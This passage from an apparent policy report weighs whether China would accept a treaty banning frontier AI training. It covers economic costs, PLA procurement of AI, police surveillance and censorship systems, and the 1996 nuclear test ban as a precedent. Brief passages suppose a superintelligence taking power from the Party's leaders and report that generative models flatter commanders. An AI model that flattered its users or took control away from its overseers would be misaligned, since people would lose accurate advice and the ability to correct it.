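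The owners would see it differently, with good reason. A write-down reduces a company's reported profit and makes borrowing harder. Alibaba launched a $10 billion share sale in August 2026 to pay for data centres and computing equipment, so its new shareholders would bear part of the loss within months or years of buying. ByteDance's landlords could be left with data halls designed for ByteDance alone. Banks that had lent against AI chips would hold collateral worth less than the loans.

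Local governments are in the weakest position. Many built their data centres through investment companies that were already deep in debt, Huxiu reports, and one project in Guangzhou stopped work in early 2026 after it ran out of money. A ban would turn some doubtful loans into bad ones. It would also give officials an excuse for projects that were failing anyway, so Beijing should expect them to exaggerate the damage.

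These losses would fall on a few well-connected organisations, while any reduction in the risk of extinction would benefit everyone. The companies and provinces also supply much of the information Beijing would use to make its decision. Compensation could weaken their opposition to a ban. In 2016 the central government set aside 100 billion yuan to resettle workers as it closed surplus coal mines and steel mills. It could afford 130 billion yuan in compensation, since it has put far more than that into its chip funds.

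### Relief from an expensive race

The ban would also save China money. A treaty that stopped both sides would let China stop paying to catch up with a richer competitor that has more than twice its data-centre capacity and much better chips. If a third of the big four's spending in 2026 went on training, ending it would free about 220 billion yuan a year, or 0.16% of GDP. At the low end of the estimates, that could cover the loss from slower growth in the first year or so, but only a small part of it by the tenth year. Investors might also be relieved, since shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, two of China's best-known AI developers, have fallen to about a tenth of their peak, according to City News Service.

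A ban on advanced AI would save China less money than it seems, because China wants its own chips for much more than AI. In 2020, before language models mattered to either government, American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, which made its phone processors. Huawei's phone business collapsed and recovered only after SMIC learned to make replacement processors. Cars, telecoms networks, power grids and missiles also need chips, and the ban would not stop Washington from restricting chips for those uses. Beijing would therefore keep paying for Chinese chipmaking machines and materials under almost any treaty.

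Under a ban, China would have to develop its chip industry with less demand from AI companies. Orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent give Huawei and SMIC a reason to expand their most advanced production, and the experience they gain improves the chips they make for other uses. Demand for permitted inference chips would replace some of these orders, but a cap on yearly output would limit how much.

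The MIRI draft's limits on research into better fabrication are a more serious problem, because a finer process improves phone processors and radar chips as well as AI chips. An exemption for other products would be hard to check, since a factory that can make a 5-nanometre phone processor can also make a 5-nanometre AI chip. The United States could also keep refusing to sell China chipmaking equipment while the treaty limited China's efforts to develop its own. Beijing would almost certainly insist on changing either the US restrictions or the treaty's research limits before it signed.

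## The military's plans for AI

China's chips and models also matter to its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA is preparing for what it calls intelligentized warfare, in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. In its doctrine, this is the last of three stages, after mechanization, which gave the army engines and armour, and informatization, which linked its units through networks. Intelligentization should help commanders understand the data these networks collect and act on it before the enemy can respond.

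Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization at the Party congress of October 2017. The defence white paper of July 2019 was more cautious, saying that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". It admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries and faced a risk of "technology surprise".

The Pentagon's latest annual report on Chinese military power, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, lists the goals of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA is to speed up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together by 2027, basically complete its modernization by 2035, and become a "world-class" force by 2049. The Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in October 2025, called for faster work on unmanned and intelligent combat forces and on ways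 to counter them.

Beijing has not published what the 2027 goal requires. The Pentagon believes it means being able to win a war over Taiwan, probably even if the United States intervenes. Having that ability would not mean China had decided to start a war. The systems the PLA fields by the end of 2027 will mostly use AI that already exists, so the ban would barely affect that goal, but it would affect the 2035 and 2049 goals much more.

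### What officers expect from AI

Chinese officers write a great deal about AI. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), at the American research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected with the PLA. They describe intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities, whose long-term aim is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century.

PLA officers hope above all that AI will speed up decisions. The PLA's main operational concept, multi-domain precision warfare, calls for combining data from satellites, aircraft, ships and radar to find weak points in the American military system and strike them. Human analysts can't read all that data in time. A ship sailing at 30 knots covers 20 nautical miles in 40 minutes but only 2.5 in five minutes, so a force that gets a report of its position sooner has a far smaller area to search.

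AI could also coordinate more unmanned vehicles than people can steer individually. One PLA unit asked suppliers for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026).

The PLA wants help with command partly because it has not fought a war in decades. Probasco and colleagues argue that decision aids are especially attractive to the PLA because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, describes a plan for troops to practise in simulated wars, the records of which would help train a future AI commander, or "command brain". NBR considers this AI commander a distant prospect.

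AI may only partly replace combat experience. A simulated war reflects its designers' beliefs about how the enemy will behave, so a model trained on many such wars may learn only those beliefs. Officers who have never fought are also less likely to notice bad advice from the model.

The military press has also begun to discuss more general AI. In January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, published an article whose title translates as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. The newspaper's editors check articles against Party and military positions, so the subject is at least acceptable, but one article on page 7 is weak evidence of a plan to build AGI for war.

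### Evidence from procurement

The PLA's public purchasing documents are better evidence of its interests than speeches. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has collected thousands of them. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analyses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The number published between May and December rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

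In all, 1,560 organisations won contracts. Most of the top suppliers were state-owned defence groups and research institutions with military ties, but companies that reported no state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts. The PLA can therefore draw on much of China's civilian AI industry.

The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. If China spends around $300 billion a year on its military, the total is only roughly a thousandth of its military spending over the two years.

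Probasco and colleagues studied a different set of documents from the same period, more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals. They found that the requests covered every area of warfare and concentrated on countering American strengths. Many were for finding ships and submarines, and others were for tracking satellites. Some units wanted software to predict political unrest, generate deepfakes or probe computer networks. Most of the requests they reviewed had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was buying prototypes to see what worked.

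Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the PLA has also been requesting general-purpose language models by name. A Reuters review carried by Taipei Times (2025) found references to DeepSeek's models in a dozen PLA tenders that year and to Alibaba's Qwen in one. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Jamestown Foundation, another American research institute, found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools within six months.

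McFaul and Bresnick give examples of these units' requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province requested a training ground for cyber operations that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models.

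These documents show what the PLA wanted, and sometimes who it paid, but not whether a product worked or reached a combat unit. They leave out classified programmes, and the requests CSET studied also leave out major weapons, so the most important projects could be missing. But CSET's definition of "AI-related" includes virtual-reality equipment and some data storage, which inflates the count. Outsiders can't easily check the requests, because they are no longer online and CSET withheld references to individual documents.

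According to the Department of Defense, China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance by the end of 2024, and the PLA is investing in and fielding satellite technology that detects and tracks objects automatically. However, the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare and experimenting with AI. The Decoder reports that China paraded unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines in September 2025. The parade showed that the hardware exists, but not how much it can do without a human operator.

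Both American sources have reasons to stress the threat. The Pentagon writes its report for Congress, which sets its budget, and McFaul and Bresnick wrote theirs to support tighter limits on chip sales. Still, CSET repeatedly says it can't measure adoption, and its evidence of wide experimentation is convincing. The evidence that general-purpose models have already changed what the PLA can do in battle is much weaker.

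### Which military uses need frontier models

The ban would affect some military uses of AI much more than others. The table lists what each use mainly depends on, which is a matter of judgement.

| Use | AI it mainly needs | Likely loss under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising ships, aircraft and vehicles in images | Small vision models | Very small |
| Drone navigation | Small models on the drone | Very small |
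| Supply and maintenance | Forecasting software, existing language models | Small |
| Coordinating many drones | Specialised models trained in simulation | Small, unless drones must interpret complex orders |
| Intelligence analysis | Existing language models for routine work, better ones for difficult judgements | Moderate |
| Planning aids and war games | Strong general reasoning | Potentially large |
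| Cyber operations | Strong programming agents | Potentially large |

A model that recognises ships is much like one that spots faulty parts in a factory. A military ship-recognition model could use a hundred times as much training compute as the factory model and still need no permission under the MIRI draft.

A large AI model is a disadvantage on a drone. The model has to run on a small chip without draining the battery. It also has to keep working when the enemy jams the radio link to headquarters, so a giant model in a distant data centre is little help.

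For these uses, the draft's limits on chip research would restrict the PLA more than the draft's compute cap. The Department of Defense expects faster, lower-power chips to underpin the PLA's plans for unmanned vehicles and quicker command. A drone with a better chip could run a better small model, even if nobody trained another frontier model. The draft would still allow better airframes, batteries and radios.

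Only some uses of AI in logistics would require more advanced systems. Forecasting when an engine will need a part is a narrow statistical problem, and existing language models can sort maintenance reports. A future agent might run a whole supply system with little supervision, but a military that fears sabotage might not let it.

Stronger general models would help most with work that requires reasoning about unfamiliar situations, such as intelligence analysis. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the commercial threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence analysis. A 2026 model can translate and summarise thousands of reports. Deciding that three dull reports together reveal a planned deployment is harder, and this kind of analysis is where the PLA could lose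 most from a freeze.

In cyber operations, a better model could find more weaknesses in software and carry out longer tasks without help. In British and American government tests, Kimi K3 performed significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. Under the ban, Chinese developers could no longer train a successor to close that gap, though they could still improve K3 through post-training within the cap.

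The PLA couldn't avoid these limits through a separate military programme, because the ban would cover that too, and it doesn't appear to have one at the frontier. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's most capable models. Stopping DeepSeek and Moonshot would therefore also stop the armed forces' main source of better general models.

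Under the ban, the PLA could still do a lot with its existing models. By the six-operations rule, it could train K3 on about 16 billion tokens of military text in one run without asking permission, equivalent to about 160,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. For a larger run, inspectors, including an American, would have supervised access to the training data. The PLA would almost certainly refuse to allow this.

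Hardware might matter as much as training. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to use with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, according to McFaul and Bresnick. The MIRI draft would let an owner keep exactly that much computing power unmonitored. K3 is far bigger and would probably need a larger cluster, so a headquarters using it might have to run its secret work at a monitored site.

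### Doubts about reliability and Party control

Many Chinese specialists doubt that military AI will work as promised. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. These writers worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors, weak testing standards and communications that might fail in a major war. Some feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack its own side.

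These articles predate DeepSeek and the current language models, which have brought new problems. A *PLA Daily* article described by the South China Morning Post warned that generative AI tends to flatter its users. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A commander who asks for an assessment of a plan they already favour could receive a polished argument for the plan.

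Better models might reduce some of these faults, and the ban would remove that chance. Better models would help less with bad data. An article published by the Royal Australian Air Force argues that purges of senior officers have increased the PLA's reliance on AI, while political pressure distorts the information that the AI depends on. If a nervous commander reports that all his ships are ready when a third are in repair, even an excellent model will plan an operation with ships that can't sail. A better model also wouldn't help much if commanders weren't free to act on its advice. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making could make that difficult.

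AI could also make it harder for the Communist Party to control the PLA, which serves the Party rather than the state. The PLA's central rule is that "the Party commands the gun". The South China Morning Post describes an experimental AI commander that had supreme authority in simulated wars but was confined to the laboratory. In reality that authority belongs to the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. A system that makes decisions in seconds leaves the Party committees and political officers who share authority in PLA units little time to take part, and it gives influence to the engineers who trained it.

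The military press, however, seldom makes this argument openly. A War on the Rocks study of *PLA Daily* found that the newspaper defended human command on professional grounds, arguing that only a person can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) also reports the newspaper's view that people should plan and AI should carry out the plans under their supervision. Officers may still worry about political risk even though the paper doesn't mention it, since the Central Military Commission controls what it prints. NBR finds that PLA researchers count political risk among the main obstacles to AI command.

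AI could also strengthen the Party's control over the military. Xi's purges have reached the Central Military Commission, and a leader who distrusts his generals may welcome AI advice to compare with theirs. Several units have asked for software that scans phones and social media for signs of gambling or other risky behaviour, possibly to monitor their own personnel. Existing models can do much of that work. The Party would lose more from a ban on tools for monitoring officers than from a ban on an AI commander it was reluctant to use, and the MIRI draft would leave those monitoring tools mostly unrestricted.

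### A war over Taiwan

The Pentagon lists an amphibious invasion, a campaign of strikes and possibly a blockade as ways China could take Taiwan by force. Each would require the PLA to locate ships and aircraft, supply its own forces and prevent or delay American intervention. Small and existing AI models could help with all of these tasks. The Pentagon already thinks Chinese strikes could be effective 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, a range that depends mainly on missiles, sensors and communications.

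An invasion would also face problems that a better language model can't solve. Troops would have to cross open water, land under fire and receive fuel and ammunition for weeks. American submarines are hard to detect because the sea is noisy and sound travels through it unevenly. Specialised AI may help sort sonar signals, and the PLA has asked for such systems, but the ban would allow them.

China would lose more in cyber operations and planning. Chinese hackers had broken into American infrastructure by 2024, so they didn't need today's frontier models to threaten it. Future models could let them attack more targets at once or adapt faster when defenders responded. Better planning aids might also help commanders coordinate ships, aircraft and missiles when the plan failed, which an inexperienced force would find especially difficult.

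China would therefore give up little military advantage in a war over Taiwan during the ban's first few years. The loss could become substantial by the late 2030s if, without the ban, general AI would have become able to manage campaigns or design much better weapons. Nobody can measure that loss now, and the PLA's current purchases provide almost no evidence of its size.

### The balance with the United States

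A military capability is valuable mainly in comparison with an opponent's. China could have weaker forces under the ban than it would have had without one and still be better placed against the United States:

gain in China's relative position = capability the United States forgoes − capability China forgoes

Suppose that, on an invented scale, continued AI progress would add 30 points to American strength over ten years and 20 to Chinese strength, while AI frozen by a ban would add 12 to each. The ban would leave the United States 18 points weaker than it would otherwise have been and China 8 points weaker, so China would gain 10 points relative to the United States. If continued progress would have added 35 points to Chinese strength instead, the ban would leave China 23 points weaker, and China would lose 5 points relative to the United States.

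There are good reasons to think the balance would move in China's favour. American companies have stronger models and better chips, and the United States has more than twice China's data-centre capacity. If frontier AI ever gave one country a decisive military advantage, that country would more likely be the United States. The ban would remove the kind of technological surprise that the 2019 white paper warns about. It would also prevent the use of AI to seek "absolute military dominance", which the Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin rejects in The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*.

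China would keep many of its strengths, including its ability to build missiles, ships and drones in large numbers close to Taiwan. If AI stopped advancing, the advantage would go to the military that used existing models better, and Probasco and colleagues warn that American leadership in model development doesn't guarantee that the US military will adopt AI faster. The two militaries may already be fairly even in adoption, since an earlier CSET study of contracts put PLA spending on AI at roughly the American level.

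Chinese officers also have reasons to fear a ban. The defence specialists in CSET's 59 articles saw AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with or overtake the United States. China is behind in submarines and combat experience, so it has more to gain from a technology that makes those advantages less important. A ban would slow that change while the United States kept both advantages. It would also leave the PLA with weaker general models for intelligence and cyber operations for as long as it lasted.

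This second argument requires China to gain more from future AI than the United States would. That is possible even if China stays behind, because a planning aid may help an inexperienced commander more than an experienced one. But the United States could use the same progress to improve its drones, cyber operations and submarine detection, and it would probably get the best models first. As long as China remains behind in models and computing power, the ban looks more likely to help its relative position than to harm it. Officers who expect China to take the lead in the 2030s would reasonably disagree.

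The argument also depends on both countries obeying the ban. CSET notes that Chinese experts often cite the American lead as a reason to speed up their own work, and that it is unclear whether China would match American restraint. A treaty that bound both sides would give China a stronger reason to stop than voluntary American restraint would. But a secret American project would be far more dangerous to the PLA than an open race, because China would have given up its chance to respond. The PLA would therefore need inspectors inside American military data centres, and the United States would demand the same access to Chinese ones. The PLA keeps important requirements of its 2027 goals secret, and it might find opening its data centres harder to accept than losing the next generation of models.

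## AI for surveillance and local government

The Communist Party relies on police, courts, censors and local officials to keep order far more often than on the army, and AI already helps all four. Officials call much of this work social governance, a term that covers public order, public services and the handling of complaints. One system often serves several of these purposes, so the same software may report both illegally parked cars and crowds.

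### Cameras

In 2011 China launched Skynet, a project to put video cameras in busy public places. *The party's AI*, a 2025 report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), notes that there is no official count of the country's cameras. Outside estimates run to hundreds of millions, and one puts Skynet alone at 600 million. During the 2010s police added face recognition, phone trackers and biometric databases. When people protested against Covid lockdowns in 2022, police traced some who had covered their faces and warned them at home.

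China's surveillance systems are good at finding people the police already want but worse at spotting danger from someone on no watch list, as Minxin Pei of Claremont McKenna College told the Financial Times. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises that newspaper's investigation. After a string of violent attacks, the public security minister issued a directive in 2024 that led police forces to upgrade their equipment. Hikvision and Huawei now sell cameras with built-in vision and language models, which can raise an alert when a crowd forms or someone on a bridge seems suicidal. Officers can also search footage by typing a description of a person's clothes, whereas older systems needed a matching picture.

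The upgrade is cheap because it builds on existing equipment. The Insider's *FT*, a Russian summary of the same investigation, gives budgets of about 1 million to 10 million yuan per district in the 12 tenders the newspaper examined. China has roughly 2,800 counties and districts, so even at 10 million yuan each, upgrading all of them would cost about 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the around 300 billion yuan spent on the first generation of the network. According to Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede înainte să te miști*, one town in Sichuan set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras, or about 5,000 yuan per camera.

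Some manufacturers claim much more. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a police equipment fair in Beijing where companies showed cameras that supposedly measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". A camera might be able to estimate a pulse from slight changes in skin colour. But guilt, illness and climbing stairs can all raise a pulse, and a sales claim is not evidence that the software can distinguish between them.

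### Pudong's City Brain

Pudong, a district of Shanghai, opened its "City Brain" in 2018. Ryan and colleagues used procurement documents and local news reports to work out how it operates. The system has three levels: small platforms in neighbourhoods and villages, larger ones in towns, and a district centre that tracks 150 "vital signs", such as emergency calls and visitor numbers in parks.

The town of Zhangjiang ordered its platform in 2023. The platform's database takes in 2,300 video sources, along with readings from water monitors, home security equipment and door sensors installed to enforce quarantine. Baidu software scans the video for problems, including illegal parking, unlicensed street vendors and gatherings of people. If it detects a crowd, it triggers an alarm, which the town can pass to the district centre. The contract doesn't specify what size or kind of crowd should trigger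 an alarm. Someone at the centre presumably decides whether to send the police, who already had access to more than 8,000 of the system's video channels in 2019.

The town's contract also calls for the software to find minor offences and enforce the law without an officer on the street. Ryan and colleagues think this could mean identifying the owner of a badly parked car and issuing a fine electronically.

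A police newspaper reported in 2020 that a similar system in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Such stories may be true but not typical. Ryan and colleagues did not check each claim in detail, and they warn that officials and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for their report, which concentrates on the uses of AI that most threaten human rights. The report is good evidence of what Chinese agencies want and buy, but weaker evidence of how well the products work.

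### Language models in government offices and courts

Local governments took up language models quickly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reports that at least 72 had deployed DeepSeek's models by late March, mostly to answer the public and help businesses. Many places lacked the computing power and energy to do more. In Shenzhen, Longgang District connected R1 to systems used by over 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Neighbouring Futian introduced 70 "AI public servants", which corrected document formatting with a claimed accuracy of over 95% (Global Times, *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees*, 2025).

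Beijing has encouraged officials to use AI for more than correcting formats. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the state planning agency, encourage government offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting events such as natural disasters. They also warn against careless adoption and urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as the levels above them.

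In the courts, AI has more influence over people's lives. Shanghai's 206 System, built by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek, combines data from police, prosecutors and judges, checks evidence, and advises on whether to arrest a suspect. Ryan and colleagues report that two academics with inside access found its assessments drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but not how it reached the recommendation.

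Shanghai's prosecutors also use language models, including DeepSeek since March 2025. If the model recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and submit a form for approval. AI saves prosecutors time (Anhui province claims that its system cuts review time for simple cases by 50% to 70%), though they hardly need it to win cases, since Chinese courts convicted 99.7% of defendants in 2024. It also helps their superiors notice unusual leniency, which a ruling party that distrusts its local officials may value as much as anything it gets from surveillance cameras.

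### Censorship

Chinese internet companies are legally responsible for what their users post, so they have a strong reason to automate censorship. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built tools for this, which they sell to smaller companies. In Baidu's version, a model estimates the probability that a picture, post or video breaks the rules. The software blocks clear violations and sends doubtful cases to a person, whose decisions help train the model.

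People still do the hardest part of censorship, because models miss satire and coded references and the Party's limits keep changing. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found employers asking for qualities such as "political acumen". Commercial models also perform poorly in Uyghur and Tibetan, so the state is paying for models that can monitor speech in minority languages.

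### Face recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether face recognition reduces protest in China, and whether police spending on it helps the companies that make it. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and searched a finance ministry database of almost 3 million government contracts for sales to police and other security agencies. Only 1,095 of the companies had won such a contract. They used official software registrations to track each company's new products.

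They first compared each prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) with itself over time, allowing for national trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, security agencies' purchases of face-recognition AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That means about 18 more incidents led to somewhat less than one extra contract, in places that averaged 1.7 contracts a quarter.

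Some other local change might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection to police budgets. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. Unrest that the weather helped to explain also led to more purchases, with a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

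Police buy the most AI where unrest is worst, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. To measure AI's effect on later protest, Beraja and colleagues instead looked at how much unrest occurred when the weather made protest more likely. In prefectures whose security agencies had one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where the agencies had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect was roughly half as large. Cameras without AI made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools.

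This is good evidence that face recognition suppresses some protest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest version of the test, the one-quarter reduction is significant only at the 10% level, though it is stronger after adjusting for population. Unlike the weather, a prefecture's stock of AI isn't random, so prefectures that bought more may also have tightened control in other ways, although adjusting for police hiring barely changed the result. The news database may also have missed protests that censors hid.

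The contracts also helped the suppliers. After a company won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. Some were for commercial customers, and the company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues therefore argue that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, though they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

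### What better models would add

All the technology in that study predates ChatGPT, and the ban would not restrict it. Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model with 300 million parameters on a billion photographs, going through them five times and splitting each into 200 patches. The training takes 1.8×10²¹ FLOP by the six-operations rule, less than a fifth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires permission. Police could keep improving such models and buying more cameras during the ban.

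Existing language models could also read far more than they do now. If each of China's 1.125 billion internet users wrote and received 2,000 tokens of text a day, the total would be about 2.3 trillion tokens. ByteDance's Doubao already processes 80 times that many tokens a day. Collecting private messages in one place would be harder than reading them.

If 600 million cameras each produced 500 tokens of video a second, they would generate about 26,000 trillion tokens a day, over 140 times Doubao's volume. No Chinese agency could run a large model on all of that, so small models in the cameras have to select footage for closer analysis. Faster chips would ease this limit more than smarter models would, and the draft restricts research on faster AI chips. The hardware rules could therefore hinder the police more than the end of frontier training would.

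Better models would mainly help with interpretation, because false alarms make prediction very difficult. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are planning a protest, and a system flags 90% of them along with 1% of everyone else. The police would get 90 correct names and about 10,000 wrong ones. If a better model flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, there would be about 1,000 wrong names, and officers could visit everyone on the list. A future model might do this by combining a person's messages, movements and bank records, though many protests start too suddenly for any model to predict.

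New laws are increasing the demand for this sort of work. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since July 2026, forbids parents from instilling in their children ideas that harm ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could supply the labour to enforce a law that broad. The ban would still let developers improve AI for this work. Without needing permission, a developer could train Kimi K3 on 16 billion more tokens of text, which is probably more Uyghur writing than anyone has collected.

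Political control has no standard measure, so any estimate of the loss is a guess. If the AI available under a ban eventually let the police prevent half of the protests that would otherwise happen, and better models would have raised that to 60%, the ban would remove a sixth of AI's contribution. A loss of around that size seems plausible for the first ten years. Anthropic expects advancing AI to contribute more. The Decoder cites its warning that China could greatly expand AI surveillance by 2028 if it closes the gap in computing power. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and more computing power would also let police make greater use of existing models.

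The loss would be much larger if AI could eventually replace most of the people who run the system. Police officers and censors need wages, and in a crisis some of them may refuse orders. A government that no longer needed their cooperation would be very hard to remove.

### Advanced AI as a threat to the Party

The same development could also threaten the Party. The Party can promote, frighten or dismiss officials, but it might not be able to correct a system that replaced them. A superintelligence that ran the cameras, the censorship and the case files would control the tools the Party uses against its rivals. Party leaders could lose power to it before anyone outside the government noticed. Generals face a similar problem with AI command, but an army spends most of its time waiting, while the domestic system makes decisions about people every day.

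Less advanced AI can cause trouble too. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study (Mei 2026), warns that AI-enabled policing may create new vulnerabilities even though it is meant to remove old ones. The Shanghai rules could create one such vulnerability. If prosecutors have to justify every disagreement with a model, most may stop disagreeing, and a fault in the model could then affect thousands of cases.

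China's Ministry of State Security has warned that AI could damage the country's ideological security, according to a post on a translation blog (Cowhig, 2026). Cowhig gives the example of networks that produce persuasive, human-sounding posts so cheaply that they could threaten the Party's hold on power. Regulators try to keep Chinese chatbots from adding to the problem through standards that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, according to the China Media Project, a research group. The first risk listed is violating "core socialist values".

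Such tests give the Party less control than they seem to, because anyone can download an open model and run it elsewhere. Ryan and colleagues showed 200 politically sensitive images to several models. Z.ai's GLM showed signs of refusing to answer on the company's own service but not on another host, so some of the censorship evidently came from the service rather than the model. A worldwide ban would leave existing models in circulation, and these can already write plenty of propaganda. But it would prevent the release of much more persuasive models, including foreign ones that Chinese regulators had never tested.

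Companies could also become a threat to the Party. By October 2024, 89 Chinese courts and other judicial bodies were using iFlyTek's language model, and the company also supplies police and prisons. A firm that owned a system able to do most intellectual work would have knowledge and abilities that its regulators lacked. But the Party has plenty of power over companies, and Beraja and colleagues point out that even China's most successful entrepreneurs have no secure protection from the state. Corporate power looks like a weaker reason for the Party to want a halt than information or disobedient AI, at least while owners can control their models.

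So far, China's leaders have acted as if they can manage these dangers. Under the AI Plus programme, government offices use more AI every year, despite the ministry's warning. This is reasonable if AI improves slowly and follows officials' instructions, because each new model would then strengthen their control a little. If the leaders came to expect superintelligence within a few years, political stability would become one of the strongest arguments for the ban.

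### Monitoring powers under the ban

The ban itself could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues raise this objection to their own treaty and concede that a government could abuse several of its provisions. The treaty would concentrate computing in known places, let officials watch training runs and require governments to keep track of AI researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

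Scher and colleagues reply that continued development carries a much greater risk of tyranny. On present trends, between one and ten people could control an obedient superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled economic and military power. A halt would give countries time to prepare. To limit abuse in the meantime, they suggest keeping the new powers narrow, placing them under several countries' control and making their use transparent.

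The comparison is persuasive for anyone who thinks superintelligence is near, but the safeguards would do little to protect people in China. The Party controls the courts that would have to enforce any limits on the state. China's police could also cite the treaty to justify questioning a researcher or seizing a private company's chips. And because the draft treaty permits inference on existing models, a city could run its surveillance system indefinitely without violating it.

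Beijing would see some of these powers as a benefit. A register of every large computing cluster would make private companies easier to supervise. Beijing would be less happy with the treaty's protections for whistleblowers, which would encourage Chinese researchers to report their own government to an international body, and with foreign inspectors at data centres that also process police video. It would probably try to move police systems to separate sites before it signed, or keep them on clusters below the 16-chip limit.

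## The nuclear test ban China signed in 1996

China disliked foreign inspectors in the 1990s too, but it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which provides for them. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996, and China signed on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, call this the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. China was well behind in nuclear weapons when it signed, as it is now in AI.

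### What China gave up

China carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996. The United States carried out about 1,030 and the Soviet Union 715. Britain also carried out 45, according to an opinion article in China Daily (2014), but it had tested in Nevada since 1962 and worked closely with American scientists. By outside estimates, China had about 300 strategic warheads in the mid-1990s, when the United States and Russia each had thousands.

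A test shows designers whether a warhead explodes as they calculated. American scientists could check their computer models against a thousand explosions and then rely on the models. Chinese scientists had far less data, and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to stop. Gill and Medeiros report that the laboratories also feared American missile defences. If those improved while China's warheads did not, China might no longer be sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

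Before signing, China carried out six more nuclear tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its average rate. Some were in July and August, months in which it had never tested before, which suggests that the laboratories were in a hurry. In October 1993 Beijing had promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996", and the Acronym Institute, which monitored the talks, says China resisted an earlier finish because it wanted to keep testing.

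The other nuclear powers had stopped testing by 1992, although France carried out six more tests from September 1995 to January 1996. After that, China was the only country still testing. It carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium the same day.

### The negotiations in Geneva

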